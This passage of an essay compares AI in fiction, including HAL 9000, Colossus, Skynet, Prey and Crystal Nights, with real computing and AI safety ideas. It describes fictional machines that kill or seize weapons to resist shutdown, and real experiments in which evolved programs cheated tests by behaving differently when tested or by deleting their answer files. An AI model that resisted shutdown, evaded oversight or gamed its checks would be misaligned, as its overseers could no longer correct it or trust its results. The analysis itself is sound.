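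Asimov's robots can also learn. Nestor 10 learns physics from the people at the base, and Calvin insists it could have worked out from experience that the physicist was insulting it.

Asimov's robots resemble symbolic systems in that their aims are built in. In his 1964 introduction, which TV Tropes quotes, he wrote that they followed "rational lines" present in their brains "from the moment of construction". As a student, Calvin learns to design brains on paper and predict how they will respond. When a robot goes wrong, she and Powell ask for the exact words of the order and use the laws to work out the fault. Faults in symbolic AI systems could later be diagnosed in the same way.

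The closest match in *I, Robot* to Rochester's remark about contradictory rules is "Liar!", though the remark describes a milder case. In the story, a mind-reading robot named Herbie has the answer to a problem that two scientists want to solve, but knows that getting it from a machine would hurt their pride. Withholding it would hurt them too, so the First Law forbids Herbie either to speak or to stay silent. Calvin repeats this contradiction until Herbie's mind breaks down. Conflicting orders later became an explanation for HAL 9000's behaviour in *2001*.

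Asimov may also have built his stories around deduction from clear laws because he wanted good puzzles. A mystery works best when readers know the rules and could solve the case themselves, and Asimov went on to write detective novels about robots.

Replacing the robots' built-in rules with training would change "Little Lost Robot" more than "Runaround." The plot of "Runaround" would not work if Speedy applied strictly ranked rules, but a trained robot with competing tendencies could get stuck in much the same way. Powell would have a harder time working out why. In "Little Lost Robot," the trouble starts when the company deletes half a sentence from the rules, and a trained network would have no such sentence to delete.

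Asimov also noticed a difficulty similar to one that builders of symbolic expert systems faced decades later, when they asked specialists to turn their judgement into rules. In "The Evitable Conflict", an official explains why the Machines can't replace expert cotton buyers. The buyers judge cotton by handling a tuft of it, but can't say exactly what they are testing, so nobody knows what information to give the Machines.

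Asimov's robots may resemble later machines partly because engineers read his stories. Asimov wrote in 1982 that he had been certain he would never see real robots, and that people working in AI now sometimes told him the Three Laws would make a good guide. Joseph Engelberger, who founded the robot manufacturer Unimation in the late 1950s, said he became interested in robots by reading Asimov as a physics student in the 1940s. Asimov estimated that Unimation had made perhaps a third of all the industrial robots then in use.

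## HAL 9000 and Skynet: computers given command

In a 1950 story, Asimov put four computers in charge of the world economy. At the time, the few real computers mostly did calculations for scientists and the military. Within ten years the US Air Force had computers that tracked aircraft and steered fighters towards them, and putting a machine in command seemed less far-fetched. The most famous fictional machine in command is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The director Stanley Kubrick and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke began developing the story in 1964, and Clarke's novel came out a few months after the film.

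HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter (Saturn in the novel). Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL knows, but Bowman and Poole don't, that the real purpose of the flight is to follow up on the discovery of an alien object on the Moon. HAL warns that the AE-35 unit, a part of the ship's antenna, is about to fail. The men find nothing wrong with the unit and consider disconnecting HAL, which then kills Poole and the three sleepers. Bowman survives and shuts down HAL's mind piece by piece.

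### What the advisers contributed

Kubrick and Clarke consulted scientists at NASA, in universities and in industry on details as small as the flight attendants' shoes, according to Dr. Dobb's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2001). Two of their advisers, Marvin Minsky of MIT and the British mathematician I. J. Good, had thought hard about intelligent machines. Minsky had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, and Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes.

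Minsky described his part in the film in an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick came to ask him about computer graphics, hoping to make much of the film with them. He later decided that animators did it better, and they drew the flickering displays by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good by then, but he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. The film went well beyond this forecast by giving HAL perfect understanding.

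In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, another part of the interview, Minsky says that Kubrick wouldn't tell him the plot, and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. But History Hit's *The Legacy of Hal 9000* attributes HAL's design and behaviour to Minsky, and the computer scientist David Stork, who edited a book about HAL, thinks only Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. Minsky may have forgotten things after more than forty years, but if he didn't know the plot, he can hardly have supplied HAL's reason for killing people.

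Good's role is harder to establish. History Hit and the Chessprogramming wiki name him as an adviser, and according to the wiki, the film and the book refer to both Minsky and Good. The best evidence of his influence is Clarke's essay *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in 1968. Clarke mentions that computers in California and Moscow are playing chess as he writes. That match ran from late 1966 into 1967, so he wrote this, and was reading Minsky and Good, while the film was in production.

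In the essay, Minsky says it is unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine, one far cleverer than any person, "the last invention that man need make". He had compared building such a machine to playing with fire, which once helped people keep the other animals at bay, and Clarke answers that this time we may be the other animals. Clarke expects machines to improve themselves rapidly in a chain reaction, with each generation lasting perhaps a few months.

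Almost none of this appears in the film. HAL doesn't improve itself or build a successor, and it wants to complete its mission rather than to rule anyone. The essay is closer to the film when Clarke blames human programmers for nearly all absurd computer errors, such as bills for a billion dollars. HAL also blames human error when it tells the astronauts about its own record. In the novel, Clarke traces HAL's breakdown to human orders too.

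### Why HAL kills the crew

The film leaves HAL's motives open. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it, and never explains its mistake about the antenna. Clarke explained both the motives and the mistake in the novel, after trying out other machines in earlier drafts.

In the earliest draft, the machine is a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates. Its designer shows it off by telling it to cut the oxygen to two hibernating men, and it refuses, citing Asimov's First Law. In a later draft, the machine is a ship's computer called Athena. When the antenna breaks loose, Athena won't let Bowman go out to fetch it, because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. Bowman has to modify the program while the antenna drifts further away. Both machines follow rules, and the Socrates scene is direct evidence that Clarke had Asimov in mind.

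HAL's trouble in the finished novel also starts with conflicting instructions. Its makers built it to process information accurately, but the mission's planners ordered it to hide the purpose of the flight from Bowman and Poole. In a passage from the chapter "Need to Know", quoted in LitCharts' *2001*, HAL has been "living a lie" for a hundred million miles and has a sense of wrongness that in a human being would be guilt.

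The strain makes HAL predict a nonexistent fault in the AE-35 unit, which keeps the antenna pointed at Earth and so maintains the link Mission Control uses to supervise HAL. HAL is unaware of the problem, and the novel compares it to a neurotic who can't observe his own symptoms. Mission Control's own HAL 9000 computers report that the one on the ship is wrong. When Mission Control starts to tell the men to disconnect HAL, HAL breaks the link.

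HAL has never slept, and it takes disconnection to mean death. According to LitCharts, it might have endured the conflict without that threat. It kills Poole while he is outside repairing the antenna, and when Bowman begins to wake the other crew members, it lets the air out of the ship.

In the 1968 story, the conflicting orders explain HAL's mistake, and the fear of disconnection explains the killings. Later accounts tend to merge the two steps. The Los Angeles Times (1997) blamed the murders on a "psychotic reaction" to programming that required HAL to lie. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer works out that killing the crew let HAL obey both orders, because nobody would be left to deceive. This explanation is a logic puzzle of the kind Asimov liked, while the earlier one, with its guilt and unnoticed symptoms, owes more to psychiatry than to computing.

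### How HAL got its brain

HAL's name suggests symbolic AI. Clarke said it stood for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer". An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb.

By contrast, the novel traces HAL to a method for growing artificial brains. In a passage that Dr. Dobb's quotes, Clarke lists three breakthroughs. Vacuum tubes made the first computers possible in the 1940s, and solid-state microelectronics followed in the 1960s. In the novel's 1980s, Minsky and Good discovered how neural networks "could be generated automatically", which let engineers grow artificial brains much as a human brain develops. Clarke adds that nobody would ever know the precise details of such a brain.

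HAL, the best-known "logical" computer in fiction, therefore nominally runs on neural networks. It also learns. The novel describes HAL as having trained for the mission like its human colleagues, and in the film HAL remembers the instructor who taught it to sing "Daisy Bell". A few weeks before the crisis, it starts making a brief electronic throat-clearing sound before unscheduled announcements. The crew think they might correct this later if it becomes annoying.

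Minsky made sense as the discoverer in 1968. Web of Stories lists the first neural-network simulator, SNARC, among his inventions, and Good had suggested in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would use artificial neural networks. The choice looks odd in hindsight because Minsky's book with Papert, published a year after the novel, helped to stop most funding for neural networks. Clarke got the decade right, although Minsky and Good had no part in the revival of 1986. In a 2001 retrospective in Dr. Dobb's, that revival seemed to have been a commercial disappointment.

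The film never explains how HAL works, but the code on HAL's screens resembles BASIC or Fortran, two ordinary programming languages of the 1960s. Stephen Wolfram makes this observation in *HAL's Legacy*, which Stork edited and *HAL ORIGINS* reprints in part.

Another contributor, Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, studied HAL's game against Poole. HAL sets a trap suited to a weaker opponent, and later plays a winning move where Deep Blue would have found a checkmate one move sooner. Campbell concludes that HAL plays as people do, and says that most AI researchers of the time probably thought computers should play that way, by explicit reasoning about each move. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kubrick copied the moves from a game two people played in Hamburg in 1913, so HAL's chess would have looked human whatever kind of machine he had in mind.

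Clarke's plot doesn't depend on neural networks. A computer running on written rules could receive the same two orders and would also have a reason to resist disconnection, since it couldn't complete the mission while switched off. HAL's grown brain mainly affects the diagnosis. Nobody can look up the faulty line in HAL's program, so Mission Control has to compare HAL with its twins.

In *2001 Double Take*, Garfinkel (1997) argues that HAL is so hard to disconnect because it can learn and because it controls the ship's systems. The second reason seems more important, because a much stupider computer could lock Bowman out if it controlled the doors.

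### Computers in air defence

In Kubrick's previous film, *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the world ends without any machine intelligence. The Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on the planet if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the device. A mad American general sends his bombers, one of them gets through, and the machine works exactly as designed. Dr. Strangelove explains that the machine is automatic because a threat deters an enemy best when nobody can have second thoughts about carrying it out.

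Real defence computers did less than these fictional ones. In 1958 the US Air Force opened the first centre of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network that would cover much of North America. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to huge IBM computers, which combined them into a moving picture of the aircraft overhead. An operator could point a light gun at a dot on the screen to find out more about it. The computers also worked out a course for a fighter to meet an intruder, and could send steering commands straight to the fighter's autopilot. The system was "semi-automatic" because people still decided which aircraft were hostile and whether to attack them.

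In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. That same year NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, began operating from its new centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In Joseph Sargent's 1970 film of the novel, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer also sits inside a mountain. It has its own power supply, and its designers have sealed it off so that no enemy can reach it.

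Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. The two computers begin with simple arithmetic and soon exchange mathematics that no human knows. The alarmed governments cut the line, and each computer launches a missile. The governments give in, but only in time for Colossus to save the American target, not the Soviet one. Engineers then try to disable the missiles one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus notices and blows up two of them in their silos. It finally announces that it will abolish war, famine and disease, and that people will have to obey it.

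Colossus is a case of misspecification, as in Williamson's story about the humanoids. The designers wanted a computer that would prevent war and got one, but they hadn't specified that people should stay in charge. The plot depends on the sealed mountain rather than on how Colossus thinks, because the precautions that keep out an enemy also keep out the computer's own designers.

### A war game against itself

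*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which 22 per cent of missile launch officers fail to launch. An official persuades the generals to replace the officers with the WOPR, a computer that constantly simulates nuclear wars. David Lightman, a schoolboy looking for new video games, dials into it by accident and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War". The screens at NORAD fill with Soviet missiles, and when Lightman later asks the computer whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is.

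NORAD had recently faced the same problem. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into its live warning system and showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers had checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused more false warnings. In both cases, people checked the computer's warning against other evidence, a step that the generals in *WarGames* have decided to weaken.

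In the film's last scenes, the WOPR is searching for the code that will let it launch real missiles. Lightman gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself. After a series of draws, it runs through its war plans in the same way, finds no winner in any of them, concludes that "the only winning move is not to play" and gives up.

A program doesn't have to learn anything to discover that noughts and crosses is a draw. It can score every finished game as +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw, then work backwards to the empty board. The value V of an unfinished position p depends on the positions q that the next move can lead to:

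V(p) = the highest V(q), if X is to move

V(p) = the lowest V(q), if O is to move

The empty board scores 0, so neither player can force a win. Programmers call this rule minimax, and most chess computers, including Deep Blue, use it.

Learning by self-play was also an old technique by 1983. In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that played against a copy of itself. One copy adjusted how it scored positions after each move, while the other kept its scoring fixed for the whole game. If the adjusting copy won, the other adopted the new scoring.

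Neither method fully explains the WOPR's conclusion. In noughts and crosses, a draw scores 0. If the computer scored nuclear war the same way, destroying both countries and leaving them alone would both score 0, and it would not favour peace over war. The WOPR gives up only if its scoring ranks mutual destruction below not playing, so either the program's author chose the scoring well or Lightman is lucky.

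*WarGames* uses machine learning to end the crisis. The danger came from giving a computer control of missiles and leaving it connected to a telephone line. President Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his top general whether something like it could really happen. His question prompted a review that led to a presidential directive on computer security in 1984.

### Skynet in 1984 and 1991

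James Cameron has often said that *The Terminator* (1984) began with a fever dream about a metal skeleton coming out of a fire. The film explains Skynet, the computer that sends the skeleton, in only a few sentences. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that Cyberdyne Systems built it for NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. It consisted of defence computers "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". Then it "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them.

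Reese doesn't say how Skynet works, but a good deal of the military AI that Cameron could have borrowed from was symbolic. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Strategic Computing, a programme that included expert systems to help commanders manage battles.

By the time of *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), neural networks were fashionable again. A reprogrammed Terminator protects the young John Connor and tells him that its processor is a neural net, "a learning computer". It also gives a fuller history of Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence decisions from humans. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. The operators panic and try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russians will fire back at its enemies in America.

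In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet attacks because it sees everyone as a threat. In *Terminator 2* (1991), people try to turn it off first, as they do with HAL. Neural networks don't explain this change, because a computer running on written rules could respond to a shutdown in the same way. The second film's added references to learning help explain how a defence system became something its makers hadn't planned, but the first film had already covered that by saying it "got smart".

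Learning plays a larger part in the story of the Terminator itself, the neural network that viewers of *Terminator 2* get to know. John asks whether it can learn things that nobody programmed into it, and much of the film shows it learning and improving. It picks up slang, and by the end it says it knows why people cry. In a scene that Cameron cut from the cinema version and later restored, the Connors have to open its head and reset a switch on its chip, because Skynet sends Terminators out alone with their learning turned off.

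Reese's remark that Skynet saw all humans as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", could describe the result of a badly written rule for identifying enemies, or of misgeneralisation, in which a system that has learned to recognise enemies recognises too many. To a present-day reader it sounds like misgeneralisation, but neither film mentions any such training.

Cameron could also have found the idea in earlier fiction. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China build computers to run a world war, and the computers link up, become conscious and kill all but five people. *The Terminator* carries an acknowledgement to Ellison, but this isn't evidence of where Skynet came from, because it was added after he complained about a different work, a 1964 television episode about a soldier from the future.

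### What the Cold War explains

| Question | HAL (novel, 1968) | Skynet (1984 and 1991) |
|---|---|---|
| What is the machine? | A ship's computer with a brain grown from neural networks | A network of defence computers; the 1991 film adds that it learns |
| Where do its aims come from? | Its makers want accuracy; officials want secrecy and a completed mission | The military wants defence; the films don't explain its wish to survive |
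| What goes wrong? | The orders conflict and HAL makes a mistake, then kills to avoid disconnection | It classes everyone as a threat (1984) or resists being shut down (1991) |
| Why does nobody stop it? | It controls the doors and the air; Bowman does stop it, after four deaths | It already controls the weapons and acts faster than people can |

Computing supplied the machines in the first row, and it made the control in the last row believable, since computers were taking over the running of spacecraft and air defence. It explains much less of what goes wrong. HAL's conflict comes from a security rule that could have put any loyal subordinate, human or machine, in the same position. American officials are keeping the discovery on the Moon secret and have decided that the two men flying the ship don't need to know about it.

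Military strategy explains why anyone would put Colossus or Skynet in command. A missile took about half an hour to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and one from a submarine might take much less, which left little time to check a warning. A government that might lose its leaders in the first minutes of an attack had a reason to let a machine give the order to fire back, and to make that machine very hard to switch off.

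Soviet engineers faced this problem in reality with Perimeter, a system that went into service in 1985 and would pass on the order for a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They considered a fully automatic version, but chose to leave the last decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. Western readers first heard of Perimeter in the 1990s, so Jones and Cameron can't have copied it, but they and the engineers had all started from the same fear of a surprise attack.

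*Terminator 2* opened in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. When John Connor hears that Skynet will attack Russia, he asks why, since the Russians are "our friends now". The Terminator's answer depends only on the Russians firing their missiles if attacked, so Cameron no longer needed a hostile superpower for his plot, as long as both countries kept their weapons ready.

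## "Prey" and "Crystal Nights": programs that evolve

In 1991, the year of *Terminator 2*, the biologist Thomas Ray of the University of Delaware published an account of computer programs that nobody had written. Ray wanted to watch evolution happen. It takes too long in nature, so he built a small world for it inside a computer and called that world Tierra, Spanish for "Earth".

SpamAssassin's genetic algorithm also used evolution, and people had chosen its measure of success. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares such a measure to the choices of a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals.

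Some researchers let programs compete for memory and processor time without measuring how well they do a chosen task. The programs that copy themselves most successfully become common. Ray set up Tierra this way.

### A parasite 45 instructions long

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put a single program in it, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. It located the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a space of that size and copied itself there. Its offspring did the same. Once the soup was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

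Ray made the copying unreliable on purpose. Each instruction consists of five bits, and the computer flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the 80-instruction program contained an error.

The pattern 1100 marks the start of the program's copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If an error flips the third digit of the first pattern, changing it to 1110, the program's search for its own end stops early, at the copying routine. The program then calculates its length as 45 and copies only that much.

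The 45-instruction offspring has no copying routine, so it can't reproduce alone. But Ray had protected each program only against overwriting, so programs could still run each other's code. The short program finds the routine in an 80-instruction neighbour and uses it to copy itself. This parasite has the advantage of being little more than half as long as its host.

Ray hadn't planned for parasites, but the error was bound to turn up. The original program has 400 bits, so roughly one faulty copy in 400 has the flip in this place, or one in every 5,000 to 12,500 of all copies. Making a copy takes about 800 steps, so the parasite should appear after about 4 to 10 million steps, or a little sooner, because Ray also flipped bits at random throughout the soup. He reports that parasites typically emerged within the first few million steps, on a laptop that ran 12 million steps an hour.

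Other kinds of program followed:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's original | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself; the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Gets past the host's resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captures the processor of a parasite that runs its code, which then copies the hyper-parasite |
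| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Copies itself only when it lies next to others like it |
| Cheater | 27 | Lies between two social programs and captures control as it passes from one to the other |

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology evolved the first time it ran without crashing. The University of Delaware's magazine Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as Ray's own program.

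Ray wrote that such creatures "invent their own fitness functions", meaning that what counts as success for one depends on what the others do. He also quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that such devices would not be useful for human purposes, because their standards might diverge from ours.

Ray thought that evolving machine code might produce viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. To prevent an escape, he ran Tierra's programs on a simulated computer, so they were only data to the real one. Another obstacle to escape was that real machine code is "brittle", in that almost any random change stops it working. Ray had to design a special language in which programs could survive their mutations.

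### Crichton's swarms

In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a company called Xymos builds clouds of microscopic robots at a plant in the Nevada desert, to serve as a spy camera for the US military. Each robot is too small to hold much of a program, so it follows a few simple rules, many of them about what its neighbours are doing. Together the robots move as if someone were steering them, but wind blows the cloud apart. Some of the robots get into the desert, where they reproduce and begin to kill animals. The company, it turns out, released them deliberately, hoping they would evolve a way to cope with wind.

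The narrator, Jack Forman, used to manage the programmers who wrote the robots' software. Large groups of simple programs tend to stop pursuing their goal, so his team had modelled the software on predators chasing prey. This helps Jack at first. He knows that a predator has trouble picking one animal out of a flock, so he gets his colleagues to walk in step, and the swarms hold off until somebody panics. But each day the swarms resemble the original program less, and Jack's knowledge of it becomes less useful. They find ways into the parked cars where people are hiding, and they learn to take on a human shape.

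The plot therefore depends on evolution. Swarms with fixed rules could still kill people, but Jack could work out how to beat them or wait for a windy day. Human programmers gave the swarms their hunting behavior, though, so *Prey* is only partly about a goal that nobody programmed.

Crichton left good evidence in *Prey* of where he got the idea. The novel opens with an essay on artificial evolution, and its bibliography includes technical work. Its other main idea, tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, had been familiar since K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced the term "gray goo".

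The speed at which the swarms in "Prey" evolve is hard to believe. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Adrian Thompson in which an electronic circuit took 5,000 generations to evolve the ability to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. At one generation an hour, that would take about seven months, and Crichton's swarms learn to impersonate people much sooner. His robots also learn from experience, which would help, though perhaps not enough to explain the difference.

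### The same swarm in 1964

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already imagined a very similar machine. His novel *The Invincible* came out as a newspaper serial in 1963 and as a book in 1964. A spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to look for a missing ship, and finds it with its crew dead. Metal "flies" killed them. A single fly is harmless, but when disturbed, the flies gather in huge clouds and produce a magnetic field that wipes the memories of people and machines.

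A scientist in the crew guesses that the flies descend from robots that an alien ship left behind millions of years ago. With their makers gone, the robots competed for energy and materials, and the small, simple kinds outlasted the large, clever ones. Butler also described machines evolving by selection, but in his account human buyers did the selecting. The flies have no plan, and the hero finally decides that people should leave the planet alone.

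Lem published *The Invincible* in 1964, long before artificial life became a research field, though its plot could pass for one from the 1990s. He needed only Darwin and cybernetics, and he knew both well. In *Summa Technologiae*, a non-fiction book from the same year, he compared biological evolution with the evolution of technology. There had also been early experiments, such as the self-copying patterns of numbers that the mathematician Nils Barricelli ran on a computer in Princeton in 1953, but Lem may not have heard of them.

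The later research seems to have changed the timescale and the people involved. Lem's machines evolve over millions of years on a planet with nobody left to watch. By 2002, a novelist could write about a company that starts the process on purpose and is in trouble within weeks.

### Breeding minds

The breeder in *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) has a grander aim. Daniel Cliff, who made his first billion from a social network for children under four, wants to create conscious minds using his processor, which is far faster than anyone else's. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, a leading AI researcher, but she tells him that speed won't help because she lacks the insight to build a mind at any speed. Daniel replies that evolution produced minds without insight.

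Julie is appalled. She says that evolution works by failure and death, and that a vast number of creatures would suffer before it produced a human-level mind. Daniel points out that she is grateful to exist despite what her ancestors went through. She answers that nobody inflicted that suffering deliberately, and that humans couldn't have come about in any other way. Daniel then argues that someone worse will do it if he doesn't. She asks how his project would prevent that, and he has no real answer.

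Daniel goes ahead with an engineer named Lucien Crace. On a simulated planet called Sapphire, they breed crab-like animals called Phites. When two groups of Phites start dissecting each other to copy useful organs, Daniel keeps those few thousand and Lucien erases ten million others. To make the Phites need language to survive, Daniel and Lucien cause famines and put new food just out of reach, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Daniel tells himself that the Phites' suffering is shallow. After they begin to talk, he finds "grief" in a list of their topics.

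Daniel abolishes death that night, and the rest of the plot follows from this decision. The computer has no room for an immortal population that keeps growing, so he makes the Phites infertile. This means he can no longer breed them for gratitude, as he had planned. He can only manage their ideas, using software that Lucien names the Thought Police. The Phites keep trying to make children even after he edits their drive to reproduce.

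Later the Phites learn to improve their own brains, and those who do so adopt a new language. Daniel's software can inspect every part of a Phite's brain but can't translate the new language, and after six months his linguists have made no progress either. The Phites found the improvement by trying thousands of small changes on one another and noticing how each one felt, and they put very little of this into words.

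Daniel gives them access to laboratory equipment in the real world so they can build a bigger computer. Instead, they use it to make a small universe and escape into it, taking his processors with them. Their escape causes a blast that burns 60 per cent of his body. In hospital, he starts planning a universe of his own and thinks about the workers he will need to build it.

The Phites want children, the aim that selection was most likely to give them, since ancestors without it would have left no descendants. They aren't trying to conquer anyone, and most of the harm in the story is harm that Daniel does to them.

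The Publishers Weekly review of *Crystal Nights and Other Stories* calls the story a critique of technologists who like the idea of enslaved creations. That describes Daniel, but Julie objects to the breeding, and her objection would hold even if he meant to set the Phites free. It would not apply to her own robots, which learn by playing with human infants. This story depends on its AI technique more than any other discussed so far. Egan had let intelligent life evolve inside a computer in his novel *Permutation City* (1994). He later wrote on his website that he regretted treating the idea so uncritically, because of the suffering it would involve.

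Nobody stops Daniel because he pays for everything himself and has no shareholders to object. The critic Karen Burnham, quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee*, joked that computer geniuses who keep their work secret don't usually get rich. But Daniel's money comes from the social network, so secrecy isn't a problem for him until he needs more processors.

### What happened in real experiments

Real digital organisms have got past their makers' controls, on a much smaller scale. To study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, Charles Ofria, one of Lehman's co-authors, had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because Ofria had used the same inputs in every test and the organisms had evolved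 to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

He then varied the inputs. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms began to perform them only some of the time, so a fair share passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking each family line and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

No organism needed to know that it was in a test. Ofria's system deleted the ones that copied quickly there, leaving those that didn't. The result resembles deception, and Lehman and colleagues compare it to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

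In another experiment, a system for repairing software scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring routine gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, so every candidate received a perfect score.

The nearest real counterpart to the Phites' language is Thompson's circuit. Thompson switched off the components that weren't connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Those components had apparently been influencing the rest electromagnetically, an effect no human designer would have thought of using.

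These anecdotes can't show how often such things happen, because the editors chose the best of 90 submissions. In most cases where something went wrong, the researchers noticed and fixed it. Crichton's and Egan's characters run their experiments where a mistake can get out before anyone corrects it.

### Selection and training

Much of this also applies to neural networks. In training, as in breeding, people choose a measure and the process finds whatever scores well on it. They don't write the resulting behaviour and may be unable to tell how the system produces it. Lehman and colleagues connect their anecdotes to what AI safety researchers call reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

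Crichton's assumption of constant change fits neural networks less well, because developers usually stop adjusting a network's weights before they release it and so can study a version that stays the same. Egan's moral objection applies only in part. Training a network doesn't require generations of creatures to starve, but if a network could suffer, it would still matter how people trained it.

The assumption about survival carries over worst. In Tierra, only copying counted, so programs that were good at getting copied took over. Even evolved programs can turn out differently when people choose what to select for. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to set the weights of a neural network that played the Atari game Q*bert, selecting for points. The network's character repeatedly jumped to its death, taking an enemy with it, because the kill earned points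 and a bug kept the game from counting the lost life.

Some pressure towards survival remains whenever programs reproduce with errors. In early experiments, researchers found that the programs they evolved filled up with junk code. The junk didn't improve a program's score, but a random change that landed in it did no damage, so programs with more junk were more likely to have intact offspring. These programs spread even though they slowed the experiment down.

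Ordinary training has no such effect, because it adjusts one network in place and doesn't breed from a population. It wouldn't favor a trait that only helped the network get copied. Companies do keep some finished models and retire others, which is a weak form of the selection by customers that Butler described. A trained machine might also resist being switched off for the same reason as HAL, because it couldn't then complete its task. But Egan could assume that the Phites wanted to continue their kind, whereas the 2025 takeover scenarios had to explain why a trained system would want anything similar.

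## The literal genie: AI that does exactly what it was asked

Natural selection gave Egan's Phites their wish for children, without anyone choosing it. In the parables that writers on AI risk told in the same decade, a person usually states the machine's aim, and the machine causes a disaster by achieving it.

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener compared automation to the magic in wish stories. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) quotes the book at length. One of Wiener's examples was "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener expected automation to be as "literal-minded" as magic. A machine playing a war game would pursue victory as its program defined it, even if its own side died out, unless that definition included survival.

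### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out one of these parables in detail in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a pocket device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind, only a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If you set it to "heads" and flip a coin, the coin will land heads.

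You can also give each outcome its own chance of causing a reset. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100.

In the parable, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The pump doesn't understand English, so you hold her photograph up to its scanner, select her body, and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air.

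Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, so the ones here are invented. In this example, an outcome's chance of escaping a reset rises tenfold for every 20 metres between your mother and the building's centre. With the pump running, each outcome's probability is its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

| Outcome | Distance | Ordinary chance | Relative chance of escaping a reset | Chance with the pump |
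|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 0 m | 89.9% | 1 | 0.9% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 20 m | 10% | 10 | 1.0% |
| An explosion throws her out | 100 m | 0.1% | 100,000 | 98.1% |

If you had scored the outcomes differently, making any future in which she is alive and outside 100,000 times more likely to escape a reset than any other, the firefighter would come more than 99.9% of the time. The pump works the same way in both cases, so the fault is in the original score, which makes this a case of misspecification.

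The pump has a safety feature called the Emergency Regret Button. If somebody presses it, the pump almost always resets that future, which should rule out anything that would upset the user. But the pump doesn't screen out futures in which the user is unable to press the button, such as one in which a burning beam falls on the user as they reach for it.

Yudkowsky then tries patching the wish. If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out only a disaster you have already thought of. Asking for her to live isn't enough, because you would also want her not to be burned or terrified, and you would rather the family dog didn't die fetching help. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A safe genie would have to share your values, and then you wouldn't need to word the wish at all.

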